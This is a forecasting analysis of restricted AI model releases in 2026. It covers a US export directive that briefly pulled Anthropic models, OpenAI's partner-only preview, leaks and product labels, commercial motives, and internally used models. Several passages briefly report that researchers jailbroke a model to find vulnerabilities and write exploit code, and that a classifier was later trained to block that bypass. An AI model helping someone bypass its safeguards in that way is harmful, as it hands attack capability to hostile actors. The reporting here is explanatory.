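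The order places the 30 days before the partner release, not before the public release as news reports often said. The public may therefore wait longer, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The difference matters for the recommended question because its own 30-day clock starts only when the first partner gets access, so earlier time in government review doesn't count. The answer depends on the length of the partner phase, which the order does not limit.

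### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI said within days that it would take part in the review (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers before it put the model on the public API on 9 June.

Even so, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its older models stayed on the API.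 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a legal tool that lets it privately notify one company that a particular item needs an export licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

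It is doubtful whether an API call is an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who calls Fable 5 receives only its answers and never sees the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best counterargument, that a rival could collect enough answers to train a similar model, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this is weak because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

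A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Just Security had expected the courts to immediately block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing. Commerce cited a statute, though it fitted badly, and Anthropic complied the same day. A weak legal basis is therefore little reason to expect a model to stay on the API over a period of a few weeks.

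### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 25 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that OpenAI would at first release its next model only to customers the government had approved. The next day, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna. About 20 customers had access, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

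Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

OpenAI was responding to a request here, not a legal order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a public post in which Altman wrote that the preview was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". This is good evidence that Sol would otherwise have been on the public API on 26 June. OpenAI's announcement weakens that evidence slightly, since it also gave uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased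 release, although OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical threshold.

Partners could call the models through the API and Codex, but ChatGPT users couldn't use them. OpenAI had promised a general release within weeks in its announcement, but its help page gave no date.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The government began to relax its controls on Anthropic the day OpenAI's preview started. It let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were organisations that officials could approve.

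On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

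OpenAI's wait ended on 9 July, when GPT-5.6 became available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API (Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026)).

| Restriction | Lever | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 offline | Export licence requirement | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | No customers |
| Mythos 5 offline | Export licence requirement | 12 to 26 June | 14 | No customers |
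| GPT-5.6 preview | Private request | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | About 20 partners |

The licence requirement itself lasted 18 days, which some coverage gives as the length of the outage. For Mythos 5, the 14-day figure applies only to the first US organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other domestic and international partners.

These dates confirm that Sol fails the 30-day test, which earlier sections called only probable. Sol reached the public API 13 days after its first outside users got it, so it would also narrowly fail a 14-day test. The 14% estimate for a model that crosses one of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds therefore stands, and the 29% alternative can be dropped.

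A voluntary review holds back the whole launch, and outsiders may never learn that it happened. A private request can leave a model on the lab's API but limit it to approved customers. Of the three levers, only an export directive has removed a model developers were already using. It did so because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. If labs start checking nationality, a future directive might leave a model available to Americans only. The recommended wording does not specify whether that would still count as a public API, so a question written after June 2026 should define this.

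### The dispute over Fable 5

The administration cited national security. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, or bypass their safeguards. The directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attributed the wider alarm to Anthropic's own warnings in April. Sacks said Dario Amodei had told Washington he had built "a cyber weapon called Mythos".

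Security experts mostly rejected the case against Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

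The government's worry had some merit, though its evidence was weak. In a brief test before launch, the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a range of harmful uses (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic also expected that somebody would eventually find one. But the Amazon technique was narrow, and on the public evidence the critics were right about it.

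This makes the directive hard to treat as a predictable response to danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and suggested that officials may have wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had also resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to a request and got a preview instead of a shutdown. This difference is what one would expect if cooperation earned milder treatment, but two cases are too few to show that it does.

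Neither company accepted the arrangement as permanent. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps tools from the developers and cyber defenders who need them. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every lab.

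The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, went further and called the result a licensing system voluntary "in name only". It argues that OpenAI agreed to the June request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That seems plausible, and if it is right, private requests will often work without further use of export controls.

### The review since August

Both interventions came before the voluntary framework existed. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the government has classified both the tests and the threshold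 for a covered model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

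Forecasters have only the launches themselves to go on, and no lab appears to have blamed the government for a delay or a limit since July. GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, so it is presumably a covered model if any model is. OpenAI began its phased release on 3 September (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), 27 days after its August warning. That gap would fit a government review of up to 30 days, but OpenAI also had its own testing to finish, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, attributed the earlier pause to safety protocols.

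Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon is similarly ambiguous. Google gave cybersecurity defenders the model about two weeks before everyone else, which is close to what the order describes for trusted partners. But Anthropic had done something similar with Project Glasswing two months before the order, so a defenders-first launch is weak evidence of government involvement.

The other autumn launches show even less sign of government intervention. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, despite headlines such as Hale's about "security worries", and GPT-6.2 Astra was in the API at launch on 17 November. Government reviews may now finish before labs announce anything, or they may rarely lead to changes. Outsiders can't tell which, but the reviews have not visibly kept a model off the public API for long.

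### What a forecaster could have seen coming

There was more warning before the GPT-5.6 preview than before the Fable 5 directive. The executive order was known 24 days before the preview, and OpenAI's agreement to take part was known about three weeks before. The action against Anthropic, 14 days before the preview, showed that the government was willing to interfere with a launch. None of these revealed that OpenAI would limit GPT-5.6 specifically, and the first report of that came only a day before the preview.

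There was no comparable notice for Fable 5. In the spring, the White House had objected to Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which was a sign of friction but gave little reason to expect a worldwide shutdown. Fable 5 had also passed its pre-release tests, but this did not prevent the shutdown. A sensible forecaster on 11 June would have put the chance of a shutdown that week very low, and that forecast would have been reasonable despite the outcome.

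It was easier to predict when the restrictions would end. Partial approval for Mythos 5 came five days before Fable 5 returned. On 8 July, a day before GPT-5.6's broad launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared it, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the exact hour in its title. Once a restriction is in place, news of partial approvals and of talks between the lab and the Commerce Department is more useful for forecasting than another round of capability tests.

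A rough rate is possible even with so few cases. No known intervention occurred in the nearly five months from 10 July to the end of November. Treating that as five months without an event, and applying the rule of succession month by month, the chance of at least one in the next three months is

1 − (6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9) = 33%

Adding June, which had interventions, as a sixth month raises this chance to 53%. Only one of June's two interventions came before launch, so the chance of an intervention that keeps a new model off the public API on its first day is about half as large, or 17% to 27%.

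To count for the recommended question, a restriction must also last more than 30 days after partners get access. Both restrictions in June were shorter than that, and the rule of succession gives a 25% chance that the next one will be longer. This puts the chance of a qualifying government restriction at 4% to 7% over three months. That adds little to the base rate for any restricted release, which is already around 95%, but it adds meaningfully to the much lower estimate for a general-purpose model with no public version. The 4% to 7% estimate should rise if the government starts asking for longer partner phases. The first public sign of that would probably be a lab announcing a preview without promising general availability within weeks.

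## Leaks, product listings and commercial motives

Unreleased models often leak by accident through draft pages, app code or cloud companies' logs. These traces are fairly good evidence that a launch is close. In the five cases below with known dates, the lab released a model within 17 days. The traces are weaker evidence of who will get access, unless the lab's own plan leaks. Forecasters also look for commercial reasons to keep a model off the API, such as high serving costs, but in 2026 labs often dealt with those by changing prices or adding filters.

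### The Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had trained a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement, in a searchable public data store. The company's content management system made files public by default, and apparently nobody had changed the setting.

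The draft was good evidence of an early launch, because Anthropic had written that training was complete and the page already had a publication date. Anthropic also wrote that it would start with a small group of organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools, and that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Twelve days later it gave Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, so the draft was right about the timing and the first users.

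The draft was less reliable on the model's name and on how long the restriction would last. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that there were two versions of the post, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara. The draft also suggested that a general release would follow, but in April Anthropic said it planned none for this model. A reader of the draft could have been confident of a partner-only launch but still unsure whether the public would get the model within 30 days.

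An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that early-access customers were testing the model, but called this standard practice across the industry. If labs also run such tests before ordinary launches, the testing is almost no evidence that a launch will be restricted.

### "Mythos 1" in Anthropic's products

On 23 May, the label "claude-mythos-1-preview" appeared in Anthropic's products. Some users briefly saw "Mythos 1" in the interface, and new text in the source code mentioned Mythos access in Claude Code and Claude Security, according to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security*. TestingCatalog thought Mythos was moving closer to public release.

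Anthropic never released a model called Mythos 1. Instead, seventeen days later, it launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for customers who already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The code was accurate about at least one product. Claude Security, which scans a company's software for flaws, later began running on Mythos 5 for Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

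The best evidence available that May was an official update on Project Glasswing, which TestingCatalog quoted. In it, Anthropic said it looked forward to "making Mythos-class models available through a general release" once it had much stronger safeguards. A forecaster who relied on that sentence would have expected something like Fable 5. The word "preview" in the leaked label could have meant either an open preview or a closed one.

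### Logs, catalogues and anonymous tests

In early February 2026, developers shared an identifier, claude-sonnet-5@20260203, that had apparently leaked from a misconfigured log on Google's Vertex AI cloud service. The public evidence was a screenshot on Twitter. Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, interpreted the final digits as a possible launch date, 3 February. Anthropic instead released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, according to AIBars' *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 Closes the Gap* (2026).

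The leaked identifier belonged to an internal version that Anthropic renamed Sonnet 4.6, according to WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 5 API Watch* (2026). Anthropic released a model named Sonnet 5 on 30 June, 147 days after the date in the identifier (Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026)). Dates in Anthropic's identifiers are not launch dates. The identifier for Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, but the model came out on 24 November 2025.

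A log entry shows that someone has loaded a model onto a server, which usually happens late in development. It is almost no help in predicting who will get access, because partner previews and public launches require the same entry. WaveSpeed recommends treating a Claude model as available only when Anthropic has announced it, listed its identifier in the documentation and added it to the API's list of models. That is a sensible check on rumours, but a resolver also has to read the access terms, because Anthropic announces and documents its restricted models too.

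Cloud catalogues give better evidence about who can use a model. AWS lists Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" that launched on 7 April 2026, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. Such entries usually appear at launch or later, so they are more useful for counting past releases than for predicting new ones. AWS also promises not to retire the model before 7 April 2027, but this protects existing customers and does not suggest that the public will get access.

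Labs also test models anonymously on comparison sites such as the one run by LMSYS. OpenAI put GPT-4o there as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" about a week before launching it, including in the API, on 13 May 2024. An anonymous test probably means the model is nearly finished. It should also slightly lower the probability of a restricted release, because a lab worried about cyberattacks would be unlikely to let strangers use the model.

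Labels in apps can be harder to interpret. In the summer of 2025, TestingCatalog found a version of Google's Deep Think in the Gemini app labeled "IMO" with a gold medal, presumably for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The label did not indicate that Google would give the full Olympiad version only to a small group of mathematicians, through the API, while subscribers to its most expensive plan would get a different version in the app.

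### A likelihood ratio from six traces

The table compares these traces with what followed. A trace counts as hinting at limits if it mentioned partners, early access or a preview.

| Trace | Hint of limits | What followed | Days | On public API within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous chatbot, May 2024 | No | GPT-4o | About 7 | Yes |
| "IMO" label, summer 2025 | No | Deep Think for mathematicians | Unknown | No |
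| "Sonnet 5" log, February 2026 | No | Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | Yes |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | Yes | Mythos Preview | 12 | No |
| "Mythos 1" label, May 2026 | Yes | Mythos 5, with Fable 5 for the public | 17 | Mythos 5: no |
| Opus 4.8 rumour, May 2026 | No | Opus 4.8 | 17 at most | Yes |

The traces are most useful for timing. By Segreto's count, Anthropic averaged one flagship release every 29 days in 2026 up to mid-July, so the chance of at least one in any 17-day period was already about 1 − exp(−17/29), or 44%. All four of the Anthropic traces came within 17 days of a release, so the rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, that the next one will too. The true figure is probably lower, because people seldom write about a leaked name that led nowhere. Only two of the four names were right, so the probability for a question that names the model should be much lower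 than for one about any new release.

For access, the likelihood ratio compares how often a hint appeared before each kind of outcome. Two of the three models that stayed off the public API had a hint, and none of the three that reached it did. Applying the rule of succession to each group gives

likelihood ratio = [(2 + 1)/(3 + 2)] ÷ [(0 + 1)/(3 + 2)] = 60% ÷ 20% = 3

This ratio is very uncertain because there are so few traces. Under the same assumptions, its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 95. The upper end is so high because three ordinary releases are too few to tell whether hints before such releases are rare or almost nonexistent.

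The classification is also debatable. The ratio falls to 2 if the "Mythos 1" label is counted as no hint, which is closer to how TestingCatalog read it, and rises to 3.75 without Deep Think, which counts as a mode under the recommended wording.

From May to October, the estimated chance that a launch included a model missing from the public API after 30 days was 26%. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises this to 51%, and the ends of the interval would give about 20% and 97%. A trace with only a name has a ratio of 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, which lowers the chance to 15%. Because this ratio comes from the same six traces, leaving the forecast almost unchanged would be safer when only a name leaks.

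A leaked plan that names a model's first users deserves more weight than a label, but it is much better evidence about launch day than about day 30. In 2026, labs gave Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected organisations first, and only Mythos Preview then stayed off the public API for more than 30 days. By the rule of succession, a general-purpose model with such a plan has a 33% chance of staying off the API that long, compared with 7% for an ordinary launch.

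### Commercial reasons to restrict a model

High serving cost is the reason with the most direct support in the Mythos draft. Partners paid five times the price of Opus 4.8 for Mythos Preview. But API customers pay for what they use, so a lab can cover the cost of an expensive model by charging more. The price also fell quickly. Two months later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). Anthropic has since lowered the price by another 20% with Mythos 5.2.

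Scarce computing capacity can even lead a lab to favour its API over its subscriptions. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to include the model in its flat-rate subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge subscribers for usage. It aimed to restore the model to the plans once it had enough capacity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Heavy users on a flat rate cost the lab more without paying more, so a lab short of capacity has reason to restrict those plans first. Codex-Spark may be an exception. OpenAI runs it on specialised chips from Cerebras, and a shortage of those chips would help explain why the model never reached the public API.

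Labs also worry that rivals will copy their models through distillation, which an API makes easier because a program can request answers in bulk. AIChief cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have cooperated to identify and block distillers, and adds that selective release gives labs something special to sell to large companies. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is more sympathetic, accepting that Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos was justified.

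The later releases fit the safety explanation better. According to Axios, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on the public API, it sent certain distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so it could deal with copying without withholding the model. If Anthropic were restricting Mythos mainly to sell exclusivity, it would probably charge extra for it, but approved customers pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as the public does for Fable 5.2. Commercial motives may still have helped keep Mythos Preview restricted in April, before Anthropic had this way of dealing with copying.

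Labs also have strong reasons to sell through an API. Keverenge reported that Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon to developers at half price until 1 December. Meta priced its first paid model at what Mark Zuckerberg said was roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable ones, while Wall Street pressed him over Meta's infrastructure spending (Quartz, 2026). A lab that keeps a model in its own app gives up API revenue and leaves developers to its rivals.

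### Codex, Deep Think and Muse Spark

The wish to draw users to the lab's own product is the best commercial explanation for app-only releases. The three main examples ended differently.

| Product | API access at launch | API access later |
|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI Codex models, September 2025 to February 2026 | None | Public after 8 to 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February 2026 | A few design partners | No public access listed by 5 November |
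| Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 | None | Selected applicants from 12 February 2026 |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Selected partners | None for the public; its successor after 92 days |

OpenAI mostly used Codex to offer models shortly before their API release. The four models that reached the API did so after an average of 17 days, and all within 30 days, so none of them counts under the recommended wording. None of OpenAI's launches from March to October 2026 was app-only, even though the company has an obvious interest in Codex. According to company data cited by Axios, people who aren't developers are now Codex's fastest-growing group of users for agentic work.

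Google has kept Deep Think in its app for much longer. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced the mode for subscribers to AI Ultra, which then cost $250 a month. Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel, so it presumably needs a lot of computing, and the high subscription price limits demand. In February, Google wrote that it was working to bring Deep Think to researchers through the Gemini API, but offered only an early-access programme. In mid-2026, Google still listed Deep Think as a benefit of eligible Ultra plans, and there is no sign of a public API release since.

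Competition may have affected when Google launched Deep Think, but it did not lead Google to give developers access at launch. The Decoder interpreted the December launch as a response to a new DeepSeek mathematics model and an expected OpenAI release. Pressure from rivals is therefore better evidence that a lab will launch a model soon than that it will offer the model through its API.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls the model "purpose-built for Meta's products", and Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool. In May, Meta extended it to WhatsApp, Instagram and its smart glasses. Meta was also trying to open an API, but by early June bugs and infrastructure problems had repeatedly delayed it, according to reports summarised in Particle.news' *Meta’s Muse Spark API Is Delayed as Company Works Through Bugs*. Meta then hoped to open the API that month. Meta's apparent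 choice to keep the model for its own products can explain why Muse Spark had no public API on launch day, but engineering problems probably explain much of the 92-day wait.

Even the end of that wait is slightly ambiguous. When Meta opened a public preview of its API with Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, Quartz reported a waitlist for new partners, but Meta described the API in a developer guide as self-serve for developers in the United States. Self-serve access meets the recommended definition of a public API, unless the question also requires access in other countries. By the time Meta expanded access globally, it was offering Muse Spark 1.3.

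The earlier count of releases gives a base rate for a text model that is already known to be launching only in an app. It includes nine such launches, counting the two with an API for partners, and four of those models were still off the public API after 30 days. By the rule of succession, the next one has a 5/11, or 45%, chance of still being off it after 30 days. For OpenAI alone, where this happened with one of five models, the chance is 29%. Muse Spark was the last of the nine, and Meta's next model has a much better chance of reaching developers at launch because Meta now has the API it lacked in April.

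## Models used only inside the lab

A model that only a lab's staff use may leave no public trace, unlike an app-only model, whose users can describe it. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Outsiders learned of it on 26 March, when Nolan reported on the leaked draft. Suppose forecasters had been asked in mid-March whether Anthropic's staff had a better model than Opus 4.6, the company's best public one. The correct answer was yes, but anyone resolving the question from public evidence would have answered no.

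Forecasters therefore have to estimate both what the lab is doing and whether the public will find out in time:

P(resolves yes) = P(the model exists) × P(the public learns of it before the deadline, if it exists)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has an 80% chance of using a stronger model internally, and that the public would learn of it before the question's deadline in half of such cases. The question then has a 40% chance of resolving yes. If the deadline passes without disclosure, the chance that the model exists falls only from 80% to 67%, by Bayes' rule: (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). Forecasters can't calculate the disclosure rate from past cases, because undisclosed models are missing from the count.

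### What counts as an internal model

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system must also be doing useful work, so a model still in development doesn't count. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, would qualify only if staff had used it for work as well as testing it.

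In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define these models by what they do. Their definition covers any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that run other models, even if it is also sold to the public. They chose this definition because one limited to exclusive use would miss many models that do safety-critical work.

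"Unreleased" is also used in different ways. Epoch AI applies the label to models that the public can't use at all. In *Model access for third parties*, Cleo Nardo counts a model as widely deployed only if almost anyone can buy tokens, and suggests asking whether PauseAI UK, a campaign group, could use it. A future Claude that Anthropic supplied only to Pfizer would not count as widely deployed.

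| Model | Only the lab's staff can use it | It does privileged tasks | The public can't buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, from 24 February | Yes, until customers began testing it | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5, from 9 June | No | Yes | By name, yes; by weights, no |
| Anthropic's "Model 2", July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

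The definition in the middle column is nearly useless for forecasting because labs routinely use their own best models, so the answer would almost always be yes. It suits regulators, who care about the damage a model can do. The strict definition in the first column fits this subject best, but under it a model can stop counting as internal once a single outside tester has access, so a forecasting question should disregard access for testing.

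Model 2 is the clearest known case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the model in a Risk Report on 14 August 2026 and said it had no current plans to release it externally. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. A question about whether a lab has any unreleased model is therefore too easy. It should require that the model be stronger than everything the lab sells and that staff use it regularly.

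A forecast about a "stronger" internal model also has to specify how strength is measured. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about one month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz presumed from Anthropic's description that the model was several releases ahead for internal work. This inference is weak, because Anthropic said only that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was less confident than in its earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

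A workable question is "Between [start date] and [end date], will a frontier lab, or an evaluator it has given access, state publicly that the lab's staff regularly use a model more capable than any the lab offers to customers, and that the lab does not plan to release it?" This would have resolved as yes on 14 August because of Model 2. Mythos Preview would not have counted, because Anthropic announced it and gave it to partners on the same day.

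### How long labs have used models before release

Labs rarely publish the date when staff first used a model, so most deployment lags have to be measured from another event. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining, the long first phase of training, to its release. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, Buck counts ten months to release from the first reports of Q*, an earlier name for the work.

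For later models, the best evidence is often the date when an outside evaluator got a copy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. Its author used Claude to compile them and spot-checked the results. Each date gives a minimum for the lag before release, because the lab had the model before the evaluator did.

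| Model | Earliest dated event | First release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers get access, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | At least 2 months |
| o1 | Reports of Q*, November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5 | Evaluator gets access, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evaluator gets access, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days |
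| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Evaluator gets access, 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025, in Codex | At least 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Evaluator starts testing, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluator gets access, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Mythos Preview | Staff get access, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | 42 days |
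| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cybersecurity finding, 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | At least 28 days |
| Model 2 | In use by 15 July 2026 | None planned | No release |

Only Mythos Preview has an exact date for staff access. The lags for GPT-4 and o1 look much longer than the rest partly because they are counted from a much earlier point in development. Counting from an even earlier point would make the lags longer still. Eli (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model, which would put about 18 months between the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Internal models also change continuously, as Kwon and Casper point out, and may move from experiments to everyday work without a clear moment of deployment.

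The lags probably shortened between 2023 and early 2026, though by less than the table suggests. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Customers could buy it too, so there was little or no gap.

That changed within weeks. Staff got Mythos Preview 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, and the public got a model of that class 105 days later, on 9 June. That model, Fable 5, was a new one, so the 105 days measure how long customers went without a model of that class, not how long one model took to ship. Staff had Model 2 by 15 July at the latest, 36 days after Fable 5 came out. Ordinary customers could therefore buy a model as strong as the best one known to be in use at Anthropic on at most 55 of the 160 days from the launch of Opus 4.6 to 15 July. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those 55 days.

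The gap at Anthropic lengthened in 2026, but OpenAI's record doesn't show the same increase, since the minimum lag is 28 days for both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. An increase at one company, for one class of model, is weak evidence of an industry-wide trend.

Longer testing could lengthen the lag before release even if a lab has no wish to withhold the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations of systemic risk. Of the five models in the table from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, only GPT-5 reached an evaluator that long before launch.

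### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether labs would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

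Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers, including three who thought it would depend on the company. The abstract reports that 17 of all 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. A lab can reserve more of its models while still selling some, so a forecaster who quotes the study should say which finding they mean.

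The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling a model helps competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned scarce computing capacity. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1 million, in which case a lab would gain more from running the model itself than from renting it out. Participants in six interviews raised the danger that others would copy or misuse the model.

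However, the need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews as a reason for labs to release their models. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing sales. In seven interviews, people suggested that governments might step in to stop labs keeping models to themselves. In June 2026 the US government instead restricted public access.

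These results are a useful list of reasons but a poor source of probabilities. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal networks and recommendations. Claude sorted the answers into categories and the first author alone identified the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. Half of 20 researchers expected secrecy, but that doesn't mean each of them gave it a 50% chance.

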